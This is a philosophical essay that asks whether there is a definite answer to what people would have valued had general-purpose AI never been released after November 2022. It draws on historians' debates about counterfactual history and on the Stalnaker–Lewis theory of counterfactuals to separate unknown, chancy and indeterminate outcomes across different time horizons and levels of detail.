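# Does "what people would value without AI" have an answer? Chance, chaos and long-range historical counterfactuals

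## The question and the distinctions it needs

Suppose that nobody had put general-purpose AI into public use after November 2022. What would people have valued in 2023, and what would they value in 2027, 2052 and 2122? General-purpose AI here means software such as ChatGPT, which will attempt almost any task that a user can describe in words. Spam filters, chess programs and the ranking of social-media posts would remain as they were. The question concerns a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. People make such claims every day about missed trains and lost elections, usually without objection. But this one covers whole societies over a century, and it is doubtful that it has a single correct answer over that length of time.

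The question matters for *alignment*, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes as the technical project of ensuring that an AI system acts reliably in accordance with the values of one or more humans, though it calls "human values" a notoriously imprecise term. AI systems may also change those values. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 13% got news from chatbots and 10% used them for emotional support or advice. Chatbots could influence people's values through such use, but these figures don't measure how much they do. A system that consults people's present opinions may therefore pick up some that earlier AI systems helped to produce. A world without AI seems to offer a neutral baseline, because we could find out what people would have valued there, compare it with what they value here, and attribute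 the difference to AI. Several alignment proposals rely on a comparison of roughly this form.

We have already moved some way from a world without AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later, according to the table of company figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that it had more than 1.2 billion by early December 2026. If every user is a separate person, that is about one person in seven. People who don't use ChatGPT aren't living in a world without AI either, since their colleagues, newspapers and politicians may be using it.

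### Four dates and three grains

The *divergence point* is the moment when the imagined history departs from the actual one, here the end of November 2022. The *horizon* is the time between the divergence point and the date in question. It is one year for 2023, and five, thirty and a hundred years for the later dates.

The answer may also depend on how much detail someone wants, which is the *grain* of the question. The finest-grained question anyone is likely to need is about one person's view, such as whether Ruth Adler, an invented Ohio nurse who was thirty in November 2022, thinks that a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die. A coarser question is what percentage of American adults agree, in a national survey, that the law should allow it. The broad direction of the country's values is coarser still, for instance whether Americans have become more or less religious since 2022.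 Someone who can't say what Ruth would think could still have good grounds for an opinion about the country.

Four dates and three grains give twelve questions, which need not all have the same kind of answer. Ruth would be 130 at the last date, 2122, so a question about a named person's view then has to be about somebody born later, and it is not obvious that the same person would be born in both histories.

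The "if" clause also leaves open why general-purpose AI is absent. Governments might have banned it, companies might have abandoned it out of fear, or the technique might have stopped improving and lost its investors. The reason may make little difference to views on assisted dying after one year, but it could make a great deal of difference after a hundred. A society that still lacks the technology in 2122 has either failed for a century to build something profitable or maintained a prohibition for several generations, and a society capable of maintaining that prohibition probably has unusual values already. The assumption that AI is absent therefore influences the answer more over longer horizons.

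### Unknown, a matter of chance, or indeterminate

We can lack an answer to a question for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. Omar leaves home without checking whether his keys are in the kitchen drawer. He doesn't know whether he would have found them if he had opened it. But the keys were either there or not, and that settles the question even if nobody looks, so the answer is merely *unknown*.

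Now suppose that Omar's sister is about to roll a fair die, and that the roll is truly random. Nobody knows whether it will show a four, and here inspecting the die or her hand would not help. The best available answer is a probability, one in six. The result is *a matter of chance*. Once the die lands, though, there will be one result that everyone can see.

Suppose instead that she puts the die back in its box. Had she rolled it, would it have shown a four? This time no die ever lands. She could have rolled it in any number of ways, and nothing in the actual world seems to make the rolls that end in a four better or worse candidates than the rest. Call each complete course of events that fits the "if" clause, and is as good a candidate as any other for what would have happened, an *eligible history*. If the eligible histories all agree on some point, the counterfactual has a definite answer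 on that point: the die would have shown a number between one and six. If they disagree, the counterfactual is *indeterminate*, meaning that it has no single correct answer. (Some philosophers deny this about the die and hold that there is a fact which nobody can ever discover.)

A counterfactual can be indeterminate even if nothing in nature is random. Suppose we ask whether Omar would have hit his head on the door frame had he been taller. He would have if he had been thirty centimetres taller, but not if he had been one centimetre taller. The physics is clear, but the question has no single answer because the "if" clause leaves his height open. The supposition about AI has much of the same vagueness, as the ban and the failed technique showed. Similarly, even if the laws of physics fix how every throw of a die ends, "had she rolled it" does not pick out a particular throw.

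The distinction matters in practice because more research may turn up an unknown fact, but it will not turn up the face that an unrolled die would have shown. Someone who keeps looking for that face has misunderstood the problem. There can still be a lot to say about an indeterminate question. For example, "how likely was a four?" may have a definite answer, one in six, even though "would it have been a four?" does not.

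What Ruth would have thought could be definite but unknown to others, or it could be indeterminate. Suppose that by November 2022 she had made up her mind about assisted dying and told nobody. Then there is a definite answer to what she would have said the following week, with or without ChatGPT, even though nobody else knows it. Suppose instead that her opinion was going to depend on which patients came onto her ward over the next ten years. The "if" clause does not settle which patients those would have been. If she meets a patient who changes her mind in some eligible histories but not in others, her opinion at the end of the decade is indeterminate, however well a researcher knew her in 2022.

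### Histories that start alike

An *ensemble* is a set of eligible histories, or of model runs that represent them, that start almost alike. Its *spread* is how much its members differ from one another at a given horizon. For a quantity such as a survey percentage, the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly a member's typical distance from the average.

How widely worlds without AI spread apart depends on how much small chance differences grow, not on how important AI is. Suppose two such worlds are identical until 1 December 2022, when a bus in Columbus runs forty seconds late in one and on time in the other. Some passengers on the late bus miss a connection they would have caught, their evenings go slightly differently, and the differences spread to people who were never on the bus. *How fragile was history?*, an essay on how easily the past could have gone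 otherwise, argues that timing shifts this small can change which child a couple conceives. Countless events of this size happen every day. Whether they leave the two worlds far apart by 2052 is a question about how societies work, and it would arise even if nobody had ever thought of AI.

Removing AI, by contrast, is one large change that every history in the no-AI ensemble shares. Its influence appears as a difference between ensembles. The *AI effect* is the difference between the average outcome with AI and the average outcome without it. If m₁(t) is the average at date t across histories with AI, and m₀(t) the average across histories without it, then

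AI effect at t = m₁(t) − m₀(t).

Suppose that in 2052 the share of Americans who favour assisted dying averages 70% across histories without AI and 74% across histories with it, and that the spread within each ensemble is five points. The AI effect is then an increase of four points. But the actual world is a single history, and support in it might well be 68%. An observer who compared that figure with the no-AI average would conclude that AI had lowered support by two points, even though AI raises it on average.

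A comparison between single histories becomes less reliable as the spread grows, even if the average effect of AI stays at four points. If outcomes in each ensemble follow a bell curve and we draw one history at random from each, the history with AI shows the higher percentage more than 99 times in 100 when the spread is one point. This falls to about 71 times when the spread is five points and about 57 when it is fifteen, which is not much better than a coin toss. So "what does AI do to this percentage on average?" can have a definite answer at a horizon where "what would the percentage have been without AI?" has none.

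Readers of *How fragile was history?* made the same point against its more pessimistic suggestions. One used the example of blackjack, where a competent player wins about 49.5% of hands and the house about 50.5%. Twenty hands can produce 1,048,576 different sequences of wins and losses, and the record looks like noise, but the house still predictably makes money in the long run. At one dollar a hand, the player's expected loss over twenty hands is twenty cents, while the typical swing from luck is about four and a half dollars. Over a million hands, the expected loss is 10,000 dollars and the typical swing only 1,000. Another reader noted that the climate is a chaotic system, yet pumping greenhouse gases into it still looks like a bad idea in expectation. One respondent agreed that a strong enough push can have a predictable effect (one can always grab hold of a swinging double pendulum)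 but doubted that anyone can work out what weaker pushes do. How strong AI's influence on values is in this sense is an open question, and the answer may depend on the time horizon.

The blackjack comparison makes the historian's task look easier than it is in one respect. Luck mostly cancels over a player's million separate hands, whereas a society goes through 2052 only once. A national percentage does average over many people, so accidents that happen to individuals tend to cancel out, which is a reason to expect less spread in the percentage than in Ruth's opinion alone. But accidents cancel this way only if they affect people separately. A war or a celebrated court case can move the whole percentage because it reaches everybody at once.

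*How fragile was history?* suggests that the broadest outline of the human past, from hunting and gathering to agriculture to industry, looks robust to any change in who was born. More specific outcomes vary. The essay supposes that if Einstein had never lived, somebody else would have found the theory of relativity before very long, but that if Dostoyevsky had never lived, nobody else would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. *Convergence* is the tendency of different histories to reach similar outcomes, as in the case of relativity. *Contingency* is the dependence of a later outcome on events that could easily have gone otherwise, and the novel is an extreme case. The essay places ideas such as liberalism and democracy between the two, and says that the great religions would have been substantially different without their founders. These are conjectures, as the essay more or less admits,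 and moral values could fall anywhere along the range.

Histories can also show *path dependence*, the tendency of early and sometimes accidental events to fix which of several outcomes a process reaches. The first few people to cross a new lawn take whatever line suits them, later walkers follow the trodden grass, and after a month everybody uses a path that nobody chose. Path dependence matters for the spread because each history can settle down while remaining far from the others. Values that have been steady for fifty years might therefore have been different and just as steady.

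### What evidence can bear on it

Nobody can rerun the United States from November 2022, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns either the AI effect or the spread. Researchers can measure an AI effect with randomised trials, giving a chatbot to some people and withholding it from others. In a large enough trial, chance events in individual lives roughly balance between the groups. Such trials reveal little about effects over decades, and they miss influences that work through the whole society, because the people without the chatbot still live in a society that has AI. Experimenters can observe spread directly by starting several groups in the same condition and letting each run separately. This is the closest anyone can get to a real ensemble of societies, though the groups are small and the experiments short.

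When a border divides a population, researchers can compare what people on each side believe decades later, a longer period than experiments cover. But each divided country offers only two histories, and the division is itself a large change, so the difference between the two sides combines the effect of the division with the ordinary spread between histories. Long-running surveys show how quickly values have changed in actual history. If the share of people giving a particular answer has rarely shifted by more than one or two percentage points in a year, a no-AI figure far from the actual one after a single year would need a special explanation.

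Mathematicians can calculate exactly how fast small differences grow in a system whose equations are known. Nobody has the equations for a society's values, so these results apply only by analogy, and the analogy needs support from studies that trace how small events alter births or the choice of leaders. Historians can test each link in a proposed chain of causes, though they rely heavily on judgement. None of these methods settles what would make a counterfactual true, which requires philosophical argument.

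Forecasting records need the most careful interpretation, because they measure what people can know. If forecasters regularly predict some feature of a society thirty years ahead, that feature cannot depend much on chance events in those years, and its spread is probably small. Failure is harder to interpret, because the outcome may have depended on chance or may have been fixed all along by causes the forecasters did not understand.

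## Historians on how far a counterfactual can be carried

Historians have argued for more than a century over whether they should ask what would have happened if events had gone differently. They usually ask this about wars and revolutions, and seldom about values. But their favourite cases, like the question about AI, involve one initial change and decades of consequences. The debate has made it fairly clear where such claims start to go wrong.

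### Taking one cause away

The classic defence of historical counterfactuals comes from a 1905 essay by the German sociologist Max Weber. The ancient historian Eduard Meyer had said that historians can't answer, and don't need to ask, whether certain wars would have broken out if the leaders who chose them had chosen otherwise. Weber replied that historians can't avoid such questions, because they have no other way to say which events mattered. Meyer himself thought that the Battle of Marathon, where the Greeks beat a Persian army in 490 BC, was decisive for Western culture, which is already a judgement about what a Persian victory would have led to.

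In Weber's procedure, the historian starts from the situation as the sources describe it, removes or alters one cause, and leaves the other conditions in place. The historian then asks what we should expect to follow, given what we know in general about how people behave. If the result would have been the same in the respects that interest the historian, the cause was unimportant. Meyer had in effect treated two gunshots in Berlin in March 1848 this way. They set off street fighting, but he thought the situation so tense that any accident would have done so. On that view, fighting would have broken out without the shots, even if nobody can say at what hour or on which street.

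Weber thought a Persian victory could be expected to produce a different Greek culture, with more room for oracles and religious authority, but not that it had to. He thought such expectations come in degrees, though in history nobody can put numbers on them. He compared them to throwing dice. The way someone shakes the box helps determine which number comes up, but no rule connects a style of shaking with a number. If the die is loaded, however, one side will predictably come up more often, no matter how people shake the box. An AI effect on values would be like the loading, while the bus in Columbus that runs forty seconds late is like one shake of the box.

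Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, also credits Weber with the advice that a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. The more we disturb people's goals, values and surroundings, the less we can predict what they will do. Suppose we want to know how the Cold War would have gone without President Reagan. It is better to imagine that the bullet which wounded him in 1981 lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ than to invent a complicated story in which he loses the 1980 election.

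Removing OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a small change of this sort, but it doesn't guarantee a world without general-purpose AI, since another company might have released something similar a few months later. To keep AI out, we have to make further changes to history, and Weber's procedure gives less guidance with each one.

### The case against "what if"

Many later historians rejected such exercises. E. H. Carr, who wrote a long history of Soviet Russia, dismissed speculation about the Russian Revolution as "a parlour game with the might-have-beens of history" (Nolan 2013, *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals*). The philosopher Michael Oakeshott held that the question in history is "solely what the evidence obliges us to conclude did take place", a remark that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes to dispute it. Carr used counterfactual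 reasoning himself, however. Lebow points out that he described Stalin as having hijacked the revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

Sunstein, in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, argues that historians cannot explain anything without counterfactuals. The claim that Kennedy's assassination caused the passage of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is also a claim about what would have happened if he had survived. Adding "probably" makes the claim more cautious, but it remains a counterfactual. Social scientists can create parallel worlds with randomised trials, but historians have to imagine them because history happens only once.

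I think this is broadly right but slightly too strong, because Sunstein says every causal claim implies that the effect would not have occurred without the cause.

 

Historians often explain an event by so many causes that it would have happened even without one of them, and that one may still have been a cause. Nolan also finds the link between causes and counterfactuals looser than many theorists assume. This doesn't help the sceptics much, because the claim that an event would have happened anyway is itself a counterfactual.

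Niall Ferguson tried to make counterfactual history respectable by restricting it. In his collection *Virtual History* (1997), he argued that historians should treat an alternative as plausible only if evidence from the time shows that contemporaries considered it. He explained in a Times Higher Education interview, *The virtual past master*, that people at the time didn't know what was coming but had several plausible scenarios in mind, which historians can recover from the documents. The rule also limits the number of alternatives, and according to the extracts in the reading notes *Ferguson 1999*, he saw it as a way to avoid choosing between a single predetermined past and an unmanageable infinity of possible ones.

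But much of history depends on things that nobody considered. The car carrying Archduke Franz Ferdinand through Sarajevo in 1914 stopped in front of his assassin because the procession had taken a wrong turn. Lebow objects that Ferguson's rule would forbid us to ask what would have happened had the driver kept to the route. It would exclude accidents, illnesses, storms and impulsive acts, along with the choices of everyone who left no written record. Ferguson himself didn't keep to the rule. In *The Pity of War* he suggested that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War, relying on a 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army. Lebow replies that the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and that Ferguson himself called the spending politically impossible.

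Even where the rule works, it covers only the beginning of a counterfactual. A historian might learn from a company's 2022 files that its managers discussed delaying a chatbot, but couldn't learn from them which options a government would have had in 2040 if the chatbot had never appeared.

Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, attacked the fashion for counterfactual history in *Altered Pasts*. He complains, among other things, that much of it is wishful thinking by conservatives. More relevant here is his objection, quoted by Sunstein, that long-range speculations "elide too many links in the proposed causative chain". Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, reads Evans as mainly targeting alternative histories that are long, complex and specific, and agrees that these are marginal to good historical work.

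Evans also accuses such writers of being inconsistent about chance, because they let an accident change everything at the start and then let one consequence follow another as if no further accident could happen. In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Evans (2014) makes this charge against Lebow's book of the same name, which imagines the twentieth century without the First World War. But he also finds it arbitrary that Lebow draws many contradictory futures from the one event. It would be arbitrary if the aim were to find the single future that would have happened, but if there are many eligible histories, an honest author should produce incompatible futures.

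### Individual fates and wider settings

In the same review, Evans says that individual fates are always subject to chance, but the wider settings in which they occur are much less so. His example is Lebow himself. In 1942 Lebow's mother handed him, a baby, to a French policeman as guards pushed her onto a freight car bound for Auschwitz, and he survived through a series of further accidents. Evans thinks the extermination of Europe's Jews depended far less on chance than Lebow's escape did.

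He makes a similar distinction within German politics. Sunstein reports that he believes Weimar democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, but accepts that this doesn't explain why the Nazis took power in 1933 rather than a military dictatorship with Nazi support. On this account, there is an answer to whether German democracy would have survived, but perhaps not to who would have replaced it. Those two dictatorships would have differed enormously, so even when the general outcome is settled, nearly everything people care about can remain open.

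A society's values belong less clearly with the stable settings. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, recalls starting his first teaching job at Brooklyn College in 1965, when American attitudes to sex, drugs and authority were changing quickly. His senior colleagues had not expected this. He attributes the change to several developments that happened to coincide. In his account, the post-war boom, cars, growing college enrolment and rock and roll had created a separate youth culture, which the contraceptive pill, the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War then made defiant. His colleagues' surprise doesn't show that the change depended on chance. But if Lebow is right that the timing mattered, a few years' delay in one of these developments could have given the country somewhat different values in 1975.

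### Why long chains fail

Lebow defends counterfactuals, but he is pessimistic about long ones, and he gives three reasons. The first is *compound probability*: a story that needs many steps is less likely than any one of them. He illustrates it with a deliberately extravagant claim, that if Mozart had lived to sixty-five there would have been no world war and no Holocaust. The argument runs like this:

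1. Mozart survives into old age.
2. He develops a new "postclassicist" style.
3. Other composers, writers and artists imitate and elaborate it.
4. Romanticism loses much of its influence as a result.
5. The change in the arts has large political effects, so that nationalism is weaker and Germany and Austria-Hungary develop differently.

The last step hides several more, such as the internal reform of Austria-Hungary and a Germany satisfied with its place in Europe. If each step has a probability of one half, five of them together have a probability of 1/2 multiplied by itself five times, which is 1/32, or about 3%. For eight steps it is 1/256, or about 0.4%. (Lebow prints .003 for eight steps, but 0.0039 rounds to .004.)

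The calculation is correct but easy to misuse. He supposes that each step has a probability of "at least" 50%, so 3% is a minimum, and the result depends heavily on the figure chosen. At 80% a step, the chance of all five steps happening is 33%, and of all eight, 17%. Each step's probability must also assume that the earlier steps have happened. Romanticism, for example, is more likely to fade once half of Europe's composers are copying Mozart than before he changed his style.

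Still, long stories quickly become improbable. Suppose someone describes a particular course of events without AI that needs one new development every year, each 90% likely given the ones before. The story has a 90% chance of being right up to 2023, 59% up to 2027, about 4% up to 2052, and about one in 38,000 up to 2122.

These are all probabilities of a single path, but an outcome that many paths reach can be likely even if each path is unlikely. Suppose that five developments could each raise American support for assisted dying by 2052: a court ruling, a change of policy by doctors' associations, a famous patient, encouraging results from another country, and an older electorate. If they are independent and each has a probability of one half, the chance that all five occur is 1/32, as in the Mozart example. But if any one of them is enough, the chance that support rises is 31/32, or about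 97%, because it fails to rise only when none of them occurs.

What actually happened can look just as improbable in advance. Lebow traces one such chain of events from 1572, when the Duke of Alba, the Spanish commander in the Netherlands, fell ill. His inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem and refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the Dutch revolt. Philip II of Spain came to believe that English support kept the Dutch fighting, and he sent the Armada against England. According to the historian Geoffrey Parker, its defeat left North America open to northern Europeans. Nobody in 1572 would have given that sequence a probability anywhere near 3%. A low probability therefore shows only that we had little reason to pick a story over the others, and the story may still be true.

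The difference between paths and outcomes also explains a puzzle in Lebow's later essay. He and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all thought it had to end when and how it did, but they also insisted that the steps they had taken part in could easily have failed. Lebow regards these views as contradictory. They are if the Cold War could not have ended as it did without those particular steps. But if other steps could have replaced them, the ending could have been nearly inevitable even though each step could easily have failed.

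### When one change brings others

The second reason is that causes are connected, so a historian can't change one thing and keep everything else the same. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the close presidential election of 1960. He was more hawkish than Kennedy, so it seems reasonable to think he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But for the same reason, Lebow argues, he might well have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If that had brought down Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba in 1962 and no missiles to bomb.

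Nixon would also have appointed a different defence secretary, who would have chosen a different chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, and promotions would have changed further down. Some of these officers had real influence during the Berlin and Cuba crises. Removing AI after 2022 would have similar side effects. The money, engineers and electricity that went into it would have gone elsewhere, and politicians would have argued about other things. Ruth Adler's hospital might have hired a few more clerks, and one of them might have become her friend and changed her mind about assisted dying.

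The third reason is that developments after the imagined result can return history to its original course. Lebow calls these developments *second-order counterfactuals*. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Armada came close to landing an army in England in 1588, and that the army would almost certainly have conquered the country. But they think the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because Philip II's successor, Philip III, was a much less capable ruler and the empire was already overstretched.

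Because later events could have undone a Spanish conquest, it is hard to show that better weather in 1588 would have made England permanently Spanish. It is safer to predict that England would have been independent in 1700, since a conquest that doesn't last leads to the same answer as no conquest. But later events needn't return everything to its old course. Lebow adds that even a brief occupation could have had lasting effects that Martin and Parker didn't consider. Sunstein describes another version of the story, in which Parker has the Spanish restore Catholicism in Britain and go on to rule North America. Even if England had regained its independence, it could have remained Catholic.

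Sunstein's comment on that version is "OK, maybe—but who could possibly know?" Like most of the historians' objections, this one is about what we can know. They say that the evidence runs out, but they seldom ask whether the question still has an answer beyond that point.

### Do small changes fade?

Lebow remarks, however, that the consequences of "many, perhaps most" changes probably fade over time, and that it is hard to tell which ones won't. He doesn't count cases to support this judgement, but it is plausible, since missing a bus usually seems to make no difference after a week.

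But a society goes through an enormous number of small events, and only a few need to have lasting effects to change its course. If one event in a million has effects that persist and grow, and a country has ten million such events a day, then ten of them will change its future every day. These numbers are invented, but they show how histories can diverge widely even if most small changes fade. To conclude that histories stay close together, we would need a reason to think that the remaining changes fade too, at least for the outcome in question.

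### Railroads, and thirty years without a technology

The best-known attempt to remove a whole technology from history is *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the economic historian Robert Fogel. Sunstein reports that Fogel built a statistical model of the American economy without railroads and found that the loss would have been modest. In Lebow's summary, the economy would have grown only slightly more slowly, because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner.

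In 1978 the philosopher Jon Elster objected to Fogel's supposition of an America without railroads in 1890, and later writers describe his objection in two ways. According to Lebow, Elster argued that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railroads too, so the supposition undermines itself. According to the philosopher Weinryb, as quoted on the collaborative wiki nLab, the objection was that an America without railroads in 1890 must have departed from the actual one much earlier, around 1830, when the first lines opened. Elster thought the historian should find a point at which history could really have branched and follow it forward from there, which in this case means working through sixty years.

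The two dates give two different questions. The first is what it would have cost to move the goods of 1890 by other means, with the farms, towns and people where they were. This measures how much railroads contributed in a given year, and a model can give a useful answer. The second is what America would have been like after sixty years without railroads, when many of the towns would have been elsewhere, and so would the people. Sunstein reports that Evans denies Fogel was asking a "what if" question, since Fogel proposed no real alternative to what happened. That is a fair description of the first question, but it can't be true of the second, which requires imagining a different America.

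Questions about AI divide in the same way. In 2052 a researcher could take chatbots away from a thousand volunteers for six months and see whether their opinions changed. But an American who turned thirty that year would have been born in 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and might have learned to read with an AI tutor. Six months without AI would leave most of the effects of that upbringing in place. To find out what people would have valued without AI, we have to start from November 2022 and follow thirty years of schooling, work and politics in a country that never had it.

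We also have to explain why the imagined world never had general-purpose AI. It still has spam filters, chess programs and ranked social-media posts, so it also has programmers, fast computers and companies that want to sell software. If people can build those things, something has to prevent them, for thirty years, from building a general-purpose system. Elster raised the same problem about cars and railroads. Lebow calls such extra assumptions *enabling counterfactuals* and insists that researchers state them. Some historians have argued, for instance, that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths in the Black Death. But people in fourteenth-century towns would first have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and then have had the power to restrict travel and trade against the wishes of rich merchants. Such a Europe would have differed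 from the real one in many ways besides its death rate.

Similarly, a lasting ban on AI would have to survive seven American presidential elections before 2052, and probably would only if many voters strongly wanted it. The "if" clause still leaves open whether a ban or a failed technique keeps AI out, so part of the difficulty in asking about 2052 is that the question is indeterminate, rather than that we don't know enough to answer it.

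Lebow uses the term *miracle counterfactuals* for suppositions that go beyond anything that could realistically have happened. His example is a Cold War without nuclear weapons. A small change might have altered the date of the first bomb, but to prevent the bomb altogether we would have to change a century of science and politics. He accepts miracle counterfactuals for testing a theory or thinking through what nuclear weapons did, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened. Delaying ChatGPT by a year would be like moving the date of the bomb, but thirty years without anything similar starts to look like a miracle counterfactual.

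### Where historians agree

The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. According to a first-person essay at History News Network, "what if?" is not a common question in university history seminars. Yet Gellately (2014), in *Altered Pasts*, a largely favourable review of Evans's book, says that historians frequently use short-term counterfactuals to weigh leaders' decisions. In 1947, for example, Stalin turned down Marshall Plan aid although his people were hungry and his country could hardly afford an arms race. A historian can briefly ask what accepting the aid would have meant, to see what was at stake. Gellately says it would be a mistake to go on from there to imagine a post-war world without a Cold War.

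Defenders of counterfactuals set much the same limit. Sunstein is willing to reject stories that depend on "wildly elaborate causal chains". Lebow thinks radical scepticism is justified about predicting anything but the most short-term outcomes. The political scientist James Fearon would go further and allow only causes close to their effects in time and, in some sense, in space. Lebow rejects this as too strict because it would rule out some of the most important uses of counterfactuals.

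Scholars still disagree about whether long counterfactual stories are useful. Rosenfeld (2014), in *Whither "What If" History?*, calls Evans's critique perceptive but flawed. Lebow values long stories because they counter *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see whatever happened as bound to happen. He cites experiments in which experts who considered other possible turns in a crisis came to see its outcome as less inevitable. Nolan accepts that benefit but suspects that short alternatives would provide it just as well. Neither claims that a long story shows what would have happened.

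Distance in time alone doesn't make a claim doubtful, though. Nolan says that Abraham Lincoln would have been president in June 1865 if John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill him that April, which looks safe, but he denies that there is any good answer to who would then have been president in 1990. He also says that Manhattan would have different street names today if the Dutch had never founded New Amsterdam. That claim spans nearly four centuries and seems just as safe as the one about Lincoln, because it doesn't specify what the names would have been or depend on any particular sequence of events after the Dutch stayed away. Historians can make claims like that across very long periods, but they generally don't try to work out what the other street names would have been.

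## Philosophers on whether there is a fact about what would have happened

The historians' doubts were mostly about missing information. *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals* distinguishes these from doubts about whether such counterfactuals have a definite answer. Philosophers have worked on the second kind of doubt for more than fifty years, and most start from a theory that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis reworked in 1973.

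### The closest worlds

A *possible world*, in this theory, is a complete way for things to have gone, with every detail filled in from beginning to end. To test "if A had happened, C would have happened", we take three steps:

1. Collect all the possible worlds in which A happens.
2. Rank them by how closely they resemble the actual world.
3. Ignore all but the closest, and check whether C happens there.

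Suppose Omar's train left on time. The claim "if Omar had overslept, he would have missed his train" is then true, because he misses it in the closest worlds where he oversleeps. In some other worlds he oversleeps and still catches the train because it leaves an hour late, but those worlds aren't among the closest because they differ from ours in a way that oversleeping didn't require.

Stalnaker at first assumed that there is always exactly one closest world. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), goes through Lewis's objections to this. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Would both have been French, or both Italian? Worlds of the two kinds seem equally close to ours. Lewis therefore required C to hold in all the closest worlds. As they disagree here, "both would have been French" is false, and so is "both would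 have been Italian". (His official definition is slightly more general: some world with A and C must be closer than any world with A and without C. This covers cases in which worlds get closer and closer without end.)

In 1981 Stalnaker accepted that the choice between tied worlds can be arbitrary. On his revised account, a counterfactual is true if it is true on every permissible choice, false if it is false on every permissible choice, and indeterminate otherwise. "Both would have been French" is therefore neither true nor false.

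This difference matters little here, as the die that Omar's sister put back in its box shows. For Lewis, "it would have shown a four" and "it would have shown something other than a four" are both false. Stalnaker holds that neither has a truth value. On either view, we can't answer "four" or "not four". Someone who prefers Lewis can read "indeterminate" as "no answer of this kind is true".

What counts as close matters more. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that Lewis's theory wrongly implies there would have been no nuclear holocaust if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, because a world in which he presses it and a wire fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that closeness isn't ordinary resemblance. On his account, avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature matters most, and a rough match with actual later events matters little or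 not at all.

In his draft book *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek argues that even "little" weight on later resemblance is too much. He imagines a coin that nobody tosses, connected to a machine that would destroy the world if the coin landed tails. If later resemblance counted even slightly, the closest worlds in which the coin is tossed would be those in which it lands heads and life goes on, so we would have to say that the coin would have landed heads if tossed.

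People can easily make the same mistake about 2052 by assuming that, without AI, the same candidates would have won every election and the same couples would have had the same children. Such histories seem closest to ours because they still resemble it after 2022. If later resemblance doesn't count, we have no more reason to say that these histories would have happened than to say so of histories in which other people won and other children grew up.

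### Who would have been president in 1990?

Nolan applies this theory when he claims that there is no good answer to who would have been president in 1990 if Booth had failed to kill Lincoln. He grants that the United States would still have existed. But many complete histories, with different presidents in 1990, are equally good candidates for how the intervening 125 years and thirty-one presidential elections would have gone. Nolan follows Lewis in concluding that none of them is the history that would have happened. He adds that the length of the calculation isn't the reason. Working through 125 years of politics would be hard even if there were a correct answer.

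Some claims about 1990 are still safe. For example, Lincoln would not have been president, because he would have been 181 years old. Nolan's own example is that if North Korea had launched a successful nuclear strike on South Korea in 2013, other countries would have condemned it and South Korea would have responded with force. There is no single timeline for that war, but he thinks every feasible timeline includes both reactions.

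Whether a counterfactual has an answer therefore depends on the exact claim and the date. If Ruth Adler had made up her mind about assisted dying by November 2022, most eligible histories probably still agree about her opinion in 2023, but by 2027 they may not. By 2052 she is about sixty in some histories and dead in others. For 2122 we can at best ask about whoever holds some position, such as the longest-serving nurse in Ohio. That is like asking about the president in 1990.

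Whether there is a fact about a survey percentage depends on how narrow a range we ask about. Suppose (the figures are invented) that support for assisted dying in 2027 lies between 66% and 76% across the eligible histories. Then more than half of Americans would definitely have been in favour, but it is indeterminate whether more than 70% would have been. If the range in 2052 runs from 45% to 90%, it is also indeterminate whether more than half would have been in favour, though more than a third still would have been. The exact figure is probably indeterminate from the start, since a survey in 2023 could easily have come out a point higher or lower.

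The same test applies to the broad direction of values. If Americans are less religious in 2052 than in 2022 in every eligible history, then they would have become less religious without AI. If a religious revival occurs in a fair number of those histories, the question has no answer. The claim that Americans would still have disagreed about religion in 2122 probably passes the test, but few people would doubt it anyway.

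### Are nearly all such claims false?

Hájek thinks that Nolan and nearly everybody else affirm far too many counterfactuals. He starts from a story of Stalnaker's in which somebody runs off with a fair coin before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can toss it, and the two argue about whether it would have landed heads or tails. Stalnaker says that neither is right, but Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong. Tails had a real chance, so it is definitely true that the coin might have landed tails. That contradicts "it would have landed heads", which is therefore false rather than merely unsettled.

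Even a very high chance of heads doesn't justify saying that a coin would land heads. Suppose a coin has a 99.9999% chance of landing heads, and someone concludes that it would land heads if we tossed it. The same reasoning applies to each toss in a series of 100 million, so it implies that all of them would land heads. But we should expect about a hundred tails, and the chance of getting none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

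The argument also applies to opinions. Suppose a thousand people each have an independent 95% chance of holding the same view on assisted dying after a year without AI. If we say that each of them would have kept her view, we have to conclude that nobody would have changed her mind. Yet about fifty people probably would have, and the chance that none would is less than one in a billion billion.

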